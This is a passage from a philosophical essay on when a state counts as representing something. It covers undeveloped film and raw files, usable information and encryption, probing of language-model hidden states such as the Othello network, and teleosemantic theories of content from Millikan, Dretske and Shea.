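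The test also helps with a puzzle that Wilson leaves open. *Editor's Introduction* (Anscomb, 2024) reports that Mikael Pettersson asked how far a picture can depart from a register and still count as a rendering of it. He used an imaginary case from the philosopher Diarmuid Costello, in which the painter Gerhard Richter projects a postcard of Cologne Cathedral onto a canvas, paints over the projection, and then drags solvent across the wet paint until little remains but grey. Is the result a photograph of the cathedral? Wilson thinks that such questions have no determinate answer and that philosophers should discuss them case by case. That may be right about the word "photograph", but we can still ask how different the canvas would have looked if the postcard had shown another building. Presumably it would have looked almost the same.

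### What Wilson and Windsor still disagree about

In *What is a Photographic Register?* (2023), Wilson replies that Windsor's phrase "determinate properties" covers two different things. She doesn't deny that the film determines a great deal. The silver clusters have definite positions and are denser in some areas than in others, which is enough to connect the photograph with the scene. But these are not pictorial features. A stable cluster may contain only four atoms, and a cluster of ten or twenty has to grow about a billionfold to become a grain of silver. Film exposed on a sunny day has areas with many clusters and areas with few, but it has no light or dark tones until someone develops it.

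To illustrate this, Wilson imagines a desert in which someone has marked tens of thousands of single grains of sand. Someone else replaces each marked grain with a rock, and then each rock with a building, until the buildings form a picture that a satellite can detect. Wilson says the marked grains were not already that picture. The example is less persuasive than it seems, because the replacements change the size of the marks but not their arrangement, and a page of print reduced to the size of a full stop is still a page of print. Film also preserves arrangement, since each part of the negative comes from the corresponding part of the exposed film, and in this respect it is more like a record than a jukebox.

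Wilson's objection to Windsor's colour example has a similar weakness. She points out that silver halides can't be red to any degree, and that colour processes have to produce a silver image before they can produce colour. This is true of the vehicle, but Windsor said that the latent image may encode an object as red, and a state can do that without being red, as the word "red" does when printed in black ink. Her objection does show that the film doesn't encode red the way a picture does, by having a red part.

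Windsor and Wilson could know where every silver cluster lies on a roll of film, and what prints every possible development would give, and still disagree about whether the roll contained images. That part of their dispute is verbal, and both come close to saying so. Windsor calls the choice between "photographic registers" and "latent photographic images" "only a matter of taste". Wilson distinguishes "photograph-1", any surface that light has marked, from "photograph-2", a stable visible image. She accepts that undeveloped film holds only the first kind, and that in ordinary conversation someone with a used roll of film may say there are 36 photos in the camera.

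Other parts of the dispute are substantive. Whether a different development would have revealed the figure in the shadow is a question for chemistry, and the answer affects what a photograph can prove. Wilson's *Against Imprinting* (2022) rejects the traditional view that a photograph is evidence because the scene imprinted itself on the film. If she is right about rendering, anyone who relies on a photograph as evidence needs to know how it was processed. She is right to warn against reading features of the result back into the state. If a decoder produces a picture or a sentence, that doesn't show that the state was pictorial or sentence-like.

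Neither side's answer would settle whether undeveloped film represents the scene. Wilson distinguishes recording from representing with the example of a tideline, which records the waves without being about them. In her view, representation requires someone's intention, so even a developed photograph may not represent anything.

She illustrates the difficulty with a light yellow lemon on a dark blue plate, which can come out in a print as a dark lemon on a light plate because silver halides are more sensitive to blue light than to yellow. The tones still depend on the scene, but the print is misleading about how light the two objects looked. The clusters in the undeveloped film accurately recorded the light to which the film is sensitive. They were already wrong only if their function was to show how light things look to people, and nothing in the silver gives them that function.

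### Raw files

Wilson thinks digital photography counts against Windsor, who doesn't discuss it. A digital camera can save a raw file, which contains the unprocessed measurements from its sensor. It would be strange to say the file has invisible pictorial features. Software can make many different pictures from it, and has to supply some of what they show. In most colour cameras, for example, each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and the software estimates the other two values from neighbouring points.

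Wilson (2024), in *Music, Visualization and the Multi-stage Account of Photography*, discusses the photographer Ansel Adams, who trained as a pianist and compared a negative to a score and a print to a performance. Wilson thinks the negative is more like a performance because it is already an image. On his account, the score is the exposed but undeveloped film, although it is an odd score because one can perform it only once. People sometimes call a raw file a "digital negative", but Wilson argues that it corresponds to undeveloped film, except that software can render it repeatedly without changing the original data.

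This matters for the argument from many possible developments. With film, the alternatives are hypothetical, since a photographer can develop a roll only once. With a raw file, anyone can keep the state fixed, change the processing and compare the pictures. Researchers can do the same with a network's hidden states by copying them and running them through as many decoders as they like.

But Wilson's second argument still fails when applied to raw files. A raw file contains a definite number for each point on the sensor, and with any given processing, different numbers would have produced a different picture. The file can therefore carry information about the brightness of the scene even if one picture made from it is dark and another pale.

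### From film to hidden states

The triple 6, 12, 2 from the multiplication example can also be developed in more than one way. It determines the expression 6 + 5x + x², and the last step supplies the value of x. When x is 10, the result is 156, but when x is 100, it is 10,506, which is 102 × 103. So the triple alone doesn't determine the answer, but with x fixed at 10, a different answer would require a different triple.

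A photographer can develop a film in many ways. Manufacturers recommend some of them, but following their advice is a convention, and Duault was free to ignore it. A multiplication routine that always puts in 10 leaves no such choice, and neither does a trained network, whose later layers process a hidden state in one particular way unless someone alters them. Researchers can decode the state in many other ways, but the machine itself performs only one transformation. Someone who argues that hidden states have content therefore has a reason to treat that transformation as special, whereas no way of developing a film is special in this sense.

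Film also differs from a network in that no part of an ordinary camera responds to the undeveloped image. The shutter and winding mechanism work the same way whether the last exposure was of a lemon or an empty plate. An instant camera develops its own prints, but it too works the same way whatever they show. In a network, the next layer computes new numbers from the hidden state, and the output can change as a result. If a state gets its content from its consumers, meaning the later parts of the system that depend on it, then undeveloped film lacks a source of content, while a hidden state may have one. Wilson could therefore be right about film even if hidden states have content before anyone decodes them.

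## Information that is present but not in a usable form

Developing a film makes a picture visible, but whatever the picture owes to the scene has to come through the exposed film. The theorem that limited the jukebox's decoder applies to all such steps, and information theorists call it the data-processing inequality. Let Y be what we want to know, X a state that depends on it, and t(X) the result of processing X without any further access to Y. Then

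I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Processing can lose mutual information but never add any. The raw pixels of a photograph therefore carry at least as much information about what it shows as any layer of an image-recognition network does, so by this measure the network's computation cannot improve on the pixels.

In the multiplication example, computing the triple allowed a linear probe to recover the product, even though it added no information about the product, which the factors already determined.

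### Measuring what a decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a way to measure this difference. Choose a class V of decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder f receives a state and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value, so a confident mistake is expensive. Then

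Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | X)],

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that decoders in the class V can reach or approach when they receive the state. Hᵥ(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that receive nothing. The usable information, Iᵥ, is Hᵥ(Y) minus Hᵥ(Y | X), which measures how much the state improves the best prediction available to the class. The class has to include decoders that ignore the state, so that receiving it can't make the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, Iᵥ is ordinary mutual information.

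With a narrower class of predictors, processing can raise Iᵥ. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says that processing only makes existing information more usable. They differ only in how they describe this. The increase does not violate the data-processing inequality, which limits mutual information, not Iᵥ.

Usable information is directional, but this does not answer the complaint that dependence runs both ways. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The input of such a function has plenty of usable information about the output, while the output has almost none about the input. In a neural network, the hidden state is easy to compute from the prompt, but recovering the prompt from the hidden state takes a search. If ease of computation decided which of the two was the sign, the prompt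 would stand for the activations.

### Two bits

Toss two fair coins and write the results as A and B, each 0 or 1. Let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| A | B | AB | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y depends only on whether A and B differ, so together they carry one bit of information about it. Either one alone carries none, because whatever A is, B is equally likely to match it or differ from it.

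Let V be the linear probabilistic decoders. Each computes a score s = uA + vB + c and converts it into a probability that Y is 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The scores for the four rows are c, c + u, c + v and c + u + v. The scores for the two matching rows add up to 2c + u + v, and so do the scores for the two differing rows. A decoder therefore can't raise its total score for the differing rows without raising its total for the matching rows by the same amount. Since a confident mistake raises the penalty more than an equally confident success lowers it, the best choice is a score of 0 in every row, which gives a probability of one half. The average penalty is then 1 bit, the same as without the state, so the usable information is zero.

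A linear threshold, which only answers yes or no, seems to do better. The rule "yes if A + B is more than ½" is right in three rows out of four, even though the usable information is zero. (No such rule gets all four, because the two differing rows would need scores above the threshold and the two matching rows scores below it, but both pairs of scores have the same sum.) As a probabilistic decoder with the score 2A + 2B − 1, the same rule gives the true answer a probability of 0.73 in three rows but only 0.05 in the last. Its average penalty is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. So whether linear decoders can get any information from this state depends partly on how we score them.

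Suppose the machine has one more unit, which multiplies A by B. The new number adds no information, since A and B already determine it. But

Y = A + B − 2AB,

and this is a weighted sum of the three numbers. A linear decoder can now use the score k(A + B − 2AB − ½) and bring its penalty as close to zero as we like by increasing k. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, and the mutual information remains 1 bit throughout. The multiplying unit is as mechanical as a part can be. It doesn't even compute the answer, since AB is 0 for one matching pair and for both differing pairs.

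### Ciphertexts and keys

The same arithmetic gives the one-time pad, an encryption method that mathematicians have proved unbreakable. Let M be one bit of a message and K a coin toss that only the sender and recipient know. The sender transmits C = M + K − 2MK, and the recipient applies the same formula to C and K to get M back. An eavesdropper sees only C. If M is 0, C equals K, and if M is 1, C is the opposite of K. Either way, C is 1 half the time, so I(M; C) = 0 and no decoder, however powerful, can learn anything about M from C alone.

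One way to encrypt a message is to number the alphabet from 0 to 25 and add a random key letter to each letter of the message, starting again at A after Z. The ciphertext IFXZ decodes to STAY with the key QMXB and to FLEE with the key DUTV. Every other four-letter message also has a key that decodes IFXZ to it.

This is a problem for the claim that a state has whatever content a suitable transformation would bring out, because IFXZ would then contain every four-letter message. A defender can reasonably reply that a suitable transformation must not depend on the message, and that the sender and recipient fixed their key in advance. With the key fixed, the ciphertext does carry the whole message, including under Dretske's definition, which allows for what the receiver already knows. But the key is then one of the background conditions, and the letters IFXZ alone do not determine which key to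 use.

Unlike a ciphertext from a one-time pad, which doesn't contain the message at all, a ciphertext from the widely used RSA scheme determines the message when combined with the public key, so somebody with unlimited computing power could work it out. Xu and colleagues point out that the RSA ciphertext therefore has the same mutual information as the plain text with anything we might want to predict. But its usable information for a class of ordinary language-processing functions is close to zero until someone decrypts it.

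The definition uses the best decoder in the class, whether or not anyone can find it. A program with the recipient's private key written into it is short and fast, so if V contained all fast programs, the RSA ciphertext would have its full usable information, even if we had chosen V to represent eavesdroppers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, avoid this by using a cryptographic definition of pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. Each test uses a new random seed, so no decoder can have the right one built in. They conclude that "information is observer dependent", because the same sequence looks random to any practical observer who lacks the seed.

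Probes raise the same issue, because training a probe means searching a chosen class of decoders, and the search can fail even when the class contains a decoder that works.

### Does a state represent something only for those who can decode it?

Baker and colleagues compare the retina's output to an encrypted file, but they point out that most people have a decoder for it in the rest of their visual system. So your retina may represent the identity of objects for you but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power.

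One argument for requiring a usable format is that it explains what the later stages of processing contribute. If representing is only carrying information, everything after the retina can at best avoid losing it. But if representing requires a usable format, later stages can turn a state that doesn't represent the object into one that does. Baker and colleagues mention a network trained only to classify objects, in which linear probes could recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or output.

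Representation can be relative to a decoder without being subjective. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of ordinary information, but the observer in the formula is only a set of functions. Once we have chosen the set and the scoring method, whether a decoder in the set succeeds is a matter of fact, even if nobody runs it.

An encrypted diary illustrates an objection to the relative view. Suppose the owner writes that a meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Wednesday, and a thief copies the diary but has no key. On the relative view, the entry is false for the owner and neither true nor false for the thief, and if the owner loses the key, it stops being false for anyone. It seems much more natural to say that the entry is false throughout and that some people can't read it. This objection is convincing for diaries, but a diary,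 like the hieroglyphs, has a writer, so the example doesn't show what would give a hidden state content that stays the same for every reader.

Choosing the decoder is a more serious difficulty. Neuroscientists usually choose linear decoders, partly because they need less data and partly to approximate what the next brain area could do. Baker and colleagues observe that a linear decoder may be too strict, since single neurons can perform non-linear operations, and also too lenient, since it can use every recorded cell while a real neuron receives input from relatively few. They accept that the idea of a usable format doesn't determine which decoder is right.

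If we judge usability by the decoder a system actually has, the retina represents objects for its owner, but so does the light approaching the eye, because the eye and brain together can work out an object's identity from that light. Allowing the decoder only one further stage of processing would rule out the light, but it would also rule out the retina. Baker and colleagues say that appealing to a person's actual visual system arguably moves the discussion from usability to use.

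The relative view might also explain error, but only if we know which rule the system follows. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a system relies on a decoder of limited power, a state that this decoder gets wrong is a misrepresentation. In the two-coin example, the rule "yes if A + B is more than ½" is wrong only when both bits are 1. The rule "yes if A + B is less than 1½" is equally accurate but wrong only when both are 0. Two other linear rules are each wrong for only one of the two differing pairs. Since each state is the only error of some equally accurate linear decoder, the class of linear decoders doesn't determine which state misrepresents.

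Usable information is therefore a good measure of how accessible something is to a specified kind of decoder, but it doesn't provide a standard of correctness.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a state preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe's success then reveals little about the state.

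Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to give the probe a second, meaningless task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can do the control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

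| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large non-linear one could have learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states have parts of speech in a convenient form. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

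The method assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after its own kind of probe scored 74 per cent on random labels even though other tests suggested that it was unusually selective. The doubt is fair, because a probe can look up a word's random label only if the hidden state makes the word easy to identify, so its success depends partly on the state.

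Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Selectivity compares how easily one kind of probe learns two tasks, and a different kind of probe may give a different result. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate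 that a state "genuinely encodes" the property.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after.

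Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent, not much better than their 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network but about 26 per cent on the untrained copy, so they can't have been working out the board on their own from traces of the moves that even an untrained network preserves. The natural conclusion was that the trained network represented the board in a non-linear form.

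Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed only the labels. Their probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels. With the colour labels, linear probes had reached 75 per cent at best and non-linear probes 98.7 per cent.

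The two-coin example explains the difference. Let W be 1 if it is White's turn, and let M be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move. The disc is black exactly when W and M differ, so "black" is W + M − 2WM, which no linear probe can compute from W and M. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda guesses that the original non-linear probes extracted these two features and combined them in this way. Nanda also found that a linear probe trained on colours did almost perfectly when restricted to only odd moves or only even moves. This fits the guess, because W is then fixed and colour depends only on M.

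Nanda's general worry is whether the probe or the model is computing the feature. For colour, the probe seems to have performed the last step. However, linear probes compute things too, including the one that recovers 156 from the triple 6, 12, 2. Restricting probes to weighted sums limits how much they can compute, but it doesn't distinguish reading an answer from calculating it.

The better evidence for the "mine" and "yours" labels is that they proved useful in other experiments. Nanda and colleagues tried to flip a disc by shifting the hidden states along the directions their probes had found. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the shift. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe with these labels works even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*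 (2025) repeated the Othello training with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

### What linear decodability depends on

Linear probes work well in a surprising range of networks, though *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that earlier research describes this success without explaining it. But they don't work everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that two language models encode the link between a country and its capital linearly, but not the link between a company and its chief executive. The linearly encoded relations tended to be those whose terms often occurred together in the training data.

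Some features have a different geometry. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Lee and colleagues count as a non-linear representation. A linear probe could still pick out any one day, because each is a corner of a seven-sided figure, but the probe couldn't find a single direction along which the days run from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday.

Lee and colleagues want every claim of linear representation to specify a model, a layer, a feature, a set of data and a permitted error, which makes the claims testable. The feature must be specified because, in the Othello studies, a linear probe could decode a disc's owner but not its colour from the same network.

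How well a probe can recover information also depends on the layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well linear probes could identify the current input token at different layers. Accuracy fell in the middle layers, partly recovered later, and fell again near the end. It is much more likely that the middle layers changed the format of the token's identity than that they erased it, because erasure would make the recovery hard to explain. This fits the proof that hidden states almost always determine the prompt.

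High decodability at every layer can also be misleading. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes of Chameleon-7B distinguished spatial from symbolic problems about equally well throughout the network, but interventions had a strong effect in only a few places.

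## Use by later parts of the same system

In one family of theories, a hidden state gets its content from what the network's later layers do with it. On these theories, the ability of researchers to decode a state with an external probe is neither necessary nor sufficient for that state to have content.

### Producers and consumers

Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that explaining a sentence's meaning by how people interpret it leaves the meaning of their thoughts unexplained. Speakers interpret a sentence by connecting it with a thought, and if that thought also got its meaning from an interpretation, it would need a further thought, and so on. Papineau stops the regress by treating interpretation as a kind of action. To interpret a state as a sign of danger is to respond to it in a way that suits danger, and that doesn't require another thought.

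Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Suppose nervous callers give the eagle call mostly at fast-moving clouds and aeroplanes. The call still means "eagle", because looking up only helps the hearers when there is an eagle. It can be false nearly every time and still be useful, because looking up takes only a moment and missing an eagle may be fatal.

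The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the terms "producer" and "consumer" for the two sides of such an arrangement. Both can be inside one animal. In the frog, part of the visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains how Millikan's theory assigns content to the signal:

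1. Identify the consumer's function, meaning the effect that caused natural selection or learning to preserve it. For the tongue mechanism, this is getting food into the frog.
2. Look at the past occasions on which the consumer performed that function in the usual way.
3. Find the correspondence between signals and the world that explains its success on those occasions.

Striking with its tongue fed the frog when the signal corresponded to food, so the signal means that there is frog food at a certain place and time. It doesn't mean that there is a small dark moving thing, because the food's darkness did not nourish the frog. One rule of correspondence usually covers a range of signals. In the honeybee waggle dance, the length and direction of the dancer's run vary with the distance and direction of nectar, so the same rule gives the content of every dance, including dances no bee has performed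 before.

Most parts of a neural network that use a hidden state produce another hidden state, not behaviour. Papineau allows for this. Some mechanisms in the visual system detect edges, and others use their output to build representations of whole objects. The edge detectors' output represents edges because the later mechanisms treat it in a way appropriate to edges.

A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates a counterintuitive consequence of Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary creatures that were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. Those kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because the hilltop was safe. The theory therefore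 implies that the state means something like "no predators here", although it seems much more natural to say that the kimu see red.

Language models raise a similar worry. All their hidden states might be about the next word, because their basic training rewards only next-word prediction. Papineau offers a partial answer. The heart helps to circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive, but its specific function is to pump, because it still performs that function if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Similarly, a component in the middle of a network may have a more specific function than good prediction, depending on what input the next component requires.

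### How training gives a state a function

Dretske first explained error by a state's role in carrying information. He later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw that functions could be ambiguous. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Their internal magnets could have the function of indicating where the safe mud is, in which case they have misrepresented it, or of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly.

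Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) concentrates on learning. According to Shea's summary in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Dretske proposes that an internal state R gets its content when learning recruits it as a cause of some behaviour because R carries information about a condition C. That information then helps to explain why the system is wired as it is. Dretske held that natural selection can't provide this kind of explanation for an individual's behaviour, but Shea's own theory covers both learning and natural selection.

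The training of a neural network fits this description rather closely. Take the lamp that lights up when a die shows an even number, and let h be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. A simple output unit has to give the probability that the number is even. It starts at ½ whatever the lamp does. The usual training method then changes the strength of the connection from h to the output in proportion to the average of

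(target − output) × h,

where the target is 1 for even throws and 0 for odd ones. With a reliable lamp, this average is 0.25, so the connection grows. If h came from an unrelated coin toss, the average would be 0 and the connection would stay where it was. The unit therefore comes to depend on the lamp because the lamp carries information about the die.

Suppose that training stops and the electrician swaps the wires, so that the lamp lights for odd numbers. The mutual information stays the same, but the network still has the connection that training built, so it gives the wrong answer on every throw. On Dretske's account, the lit lamp still has the function of indicating an even number, so it misrepresents the die. If training resumed, the connection would shrink and eventually reverse, and the lit lamp would come to mean "odd", though the account doesn't specify exactly when.

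### Exploited relations

Shea thinks a state needs more than a consumer and a history to have content. On his view, content should explain how a system does what it does, and not merely classify its states by the behaviour they lead to. He starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised. Deliberate design can also create task functions. A component R represents a condition C if the correlation between R and C plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm.

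Shea illustrates "unmediated" with a machine that moves along a bench to a power source. An internal quantity r correlates with the machine's position, another quantity t correlates with the position of the source, and the difference δ = t − r determines the machine's speed. If light falls on the bench from one end, r also correlates with brightness. Position directly explains why the machine reaches the source, whereas brightness explains it only if we add that brightness varies with position. So r represents position. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains, since for a machine this simple nothing determines whether t represents the location of a power source or of something worth reaching.

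States further from the output need a different treatment, because what they correlate with may not explain why the behaviour succeeded. In a reply to reviewers, Shea discusses a visual system in which one state correlates with the colour of surfaces and another with local motion. The system combines them to produce a third state, which correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving. Only the object's direction explains why reaching for the object succeeded. The two earlier states represent colour and local motion because colour and local motion together make the object's direction more probable, in a way that matches the steps by which the two states produce the third.

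This gives a fairly definite answer for 6, 12, 2, at least if the multiplication routine has a task function by design. The last step works because the three numbers are the values of (2 + x)(3 + x) at 0, 1 and −1, so that is what they represent. They don't yet represent 156. Shea observes that assigning the same content to every stage of a process is possible, but generally explains less about how the system performs its task. If the triple already represented 156, it would be hard to say what interpolation contributed. The 14 that the slip put in place of 12 therefore misrepresents the value at 1, even before the last step begins.

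Shea's second kind of exploited relation is structural correspondence. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places become linked, so that activity in one tends to set off the other. Later, while the rat is at rest, the cells fire in sequences, and it tends to take the route whose sequence is shortest. Formally, there is a mapping f from cells to places such that

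V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b)),

where V is the relation of one cell's setting off another and H is nearness in space.

Mappings of this kind are too easy to find. For example, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond, under some mapping, to the towns and rivers of India. Shea therefore requires that later processing be systematically sensitive to V, and that H matter for the system's task functions. The rat's brain meets both conditions, but the pebbles do not, because nobody uses them to navigate India.

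Shea applies the same test to vervet monkeys' alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards than snakes, so one can define a relation among the three calls that mirrors relative height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so the relation represents nothing. Shea says the same of the relations between bee dances, since a bee that follows one dance doesn't compare it with another.

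The requirement of robustness excludes some simple machines. When someone pulls a rifle's trigger and the firing pin moves, saying that the pin's movement represents the finger's movement only relabels the steps of an ordinary causal chain. According to Shea, content explains more when many different inputs lead to one internal state, or many different movements lead to one result, because it then picks out a pattern that a list of local causes would leave out. The magnetic bacteria, as usually described, don't meet this standard, so on Shea's theory they have no representations that could be wrong.

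### From theories to tests

Harding turns what these theories have in common into conditions that researchers can test on a language model. Let D be a set of inputs that make up a task, and h(D) the set of hidden states they produce at one point in the network. Then h(D) represents a property Z of the inputs if

- h(D) carries information about Z,
- the system uses that information to perform the task, and
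- a particular state h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for its input s.

Harding regards these three conditions as building blocks of a theory, not as a strict definition. Testing the first requires a probe, and testing the other two requires interventions.

One of Harding's examples is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. If so, a probe for parts of speech should classify the hidden state for "waltzes" as a verb. Removing information about parts of speech, while leaving the state otherwise unchanged, should make the model worse at judging grammar in general. Changing this one state so that it indicates a noun should correct the model's judgement of this sentence. If the probe classifies the state as a verb but changing it to indicate a noun doesn't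 correct the judgement, the model may have contained a mistake about "waltzes" that did not cause its wrong judgement.

Harding's task D is meant to play the role of Shea's task function, but it isn't obvious which process stabilises the behaviour of a modern language model. Developers train the model first to predict text and then on different objectives. It can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its connections. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats this as less of a problem, arguing that training satisfies the condition that representations emerge from something like selection.

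### Content that nothing uses yet

A person may use a chart of a coast for years only to identify harbours, and then learn to measure distances on it. It seems obvious that the chart showed the distances all along. Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, base an objection to theories like Millikan's on cases of this general kind. They define unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it is currently unable to exploit, and they hold that cognitive science can't do without it. We can set out the argument like this:

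1. A system sometimes learns to do something new by drawing on a representation it already has.
2. The best explanation of why it could learn this is that the representation already had the relevant content.
3. If content came from use, the representation would have acquired that content only once the system used it.
4. So content doesn't come from use.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is plausible. Someone with a good chart can learn to measure distances in a few minutes, but nobody can learn this from a list of harbours alone. *Why it doesn’t matter to metaphysics what Mary learns* treats this kind of learning as common. It discusses the thought experiment in which Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour, sees a colour for the first time, and it argues that she learns something new by exploiting representational resources she had not used before.

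The premise matters, for example, when developers adapt a neural network trained on one task to another, which they often do with relatively few new examples. The adaptation can be quick because the hidden states already carry the information that the new task needs. This leaves open whether the states already represented that information before the adaptation.

Defenders of use can reply that many apparent examples involve content that the system does use, though not for this purpose. For example, a rat may have travelled from its nest to food but never from the food to water. Its later processing handles the link between any two neighbouring cells in the same way, so the links between food and water have content before the rat first takes that route. Shea's condition of systematic sensitivity has this consequence, and so does Millikan's mapping rule, which covers bee dances that no bee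 has yet performed. Shea also describes how a new cell could come to represent a place solely through its links with other cells, before it had ever responded to that place. None of these theories requires each content to have its own history of use, which would be a serious problem for a theory of use.

The reply doesn't cover relations of a kind that the system has never used. For these, Shea can deny the second premise. He distinguishes three kinds of correspondence: those a system exploits, those that are exploitable because later processing is already sensitive to them, and those that are only potentially exploitable because the system could easily become sensitive to them. Before a rat's cells have any links, their responses to places are already useful, and Shea doesn't deny that the rat can build on them. This potential explains the learning, just as a tree's hardness explains why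 someone could make a good table from it even though the tree wasn't already a table.

The chart makes this account look inadequate, but its maker drew it to scale and meant it to show distances. Like the hieroglyphs, it has a source of meaning that a hidden state lacks. Without a maker, it is difficult to count some unexploited relations as content without counting too many. The relation among vervet calls that mirrors the heights of predators is also unexploited, and so are the relations among the pebbles. Cummins and colleagues suggest that philosophers have overlooked unexploited content partly because they fail to distinguish representation from indication. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every representation as a signal that something is present, since a map does more than that. But the distinction doesn't settle which of a state's countless unused correspondences are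 contents.

The objection therefore shows that use must be general, in that a system can give content to a whole range of states by having a way of using that kind of state. It doesn't show that a state can have content when nothing in the system has ever been sensitive to the relevant relation. If content depends on use in this way, two networks could have identical hidden states with different contents because their later layers differ. Cummins and colleagues would presumably find that unacceptable, but it is the expected result for a theory based on use.

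### Decodable but unused

Neuroscientists have found signals that the brain apparently does not use. Many had assumed that activity in one region of the parietal lobe was important to decisions because it carried the relevant information. Shea cites a 2016 experiment in which Leor Katz and colleagues suppressed the region with a drug and found that behaviour did not change.

Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy reported a similar result for language networks in 2021. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense was the same in every example. Tense therefore could not help with the task, but probes could still recover it from the hidden states. This was largely because the networks started with word vectors from earlier training, which already carried the information.

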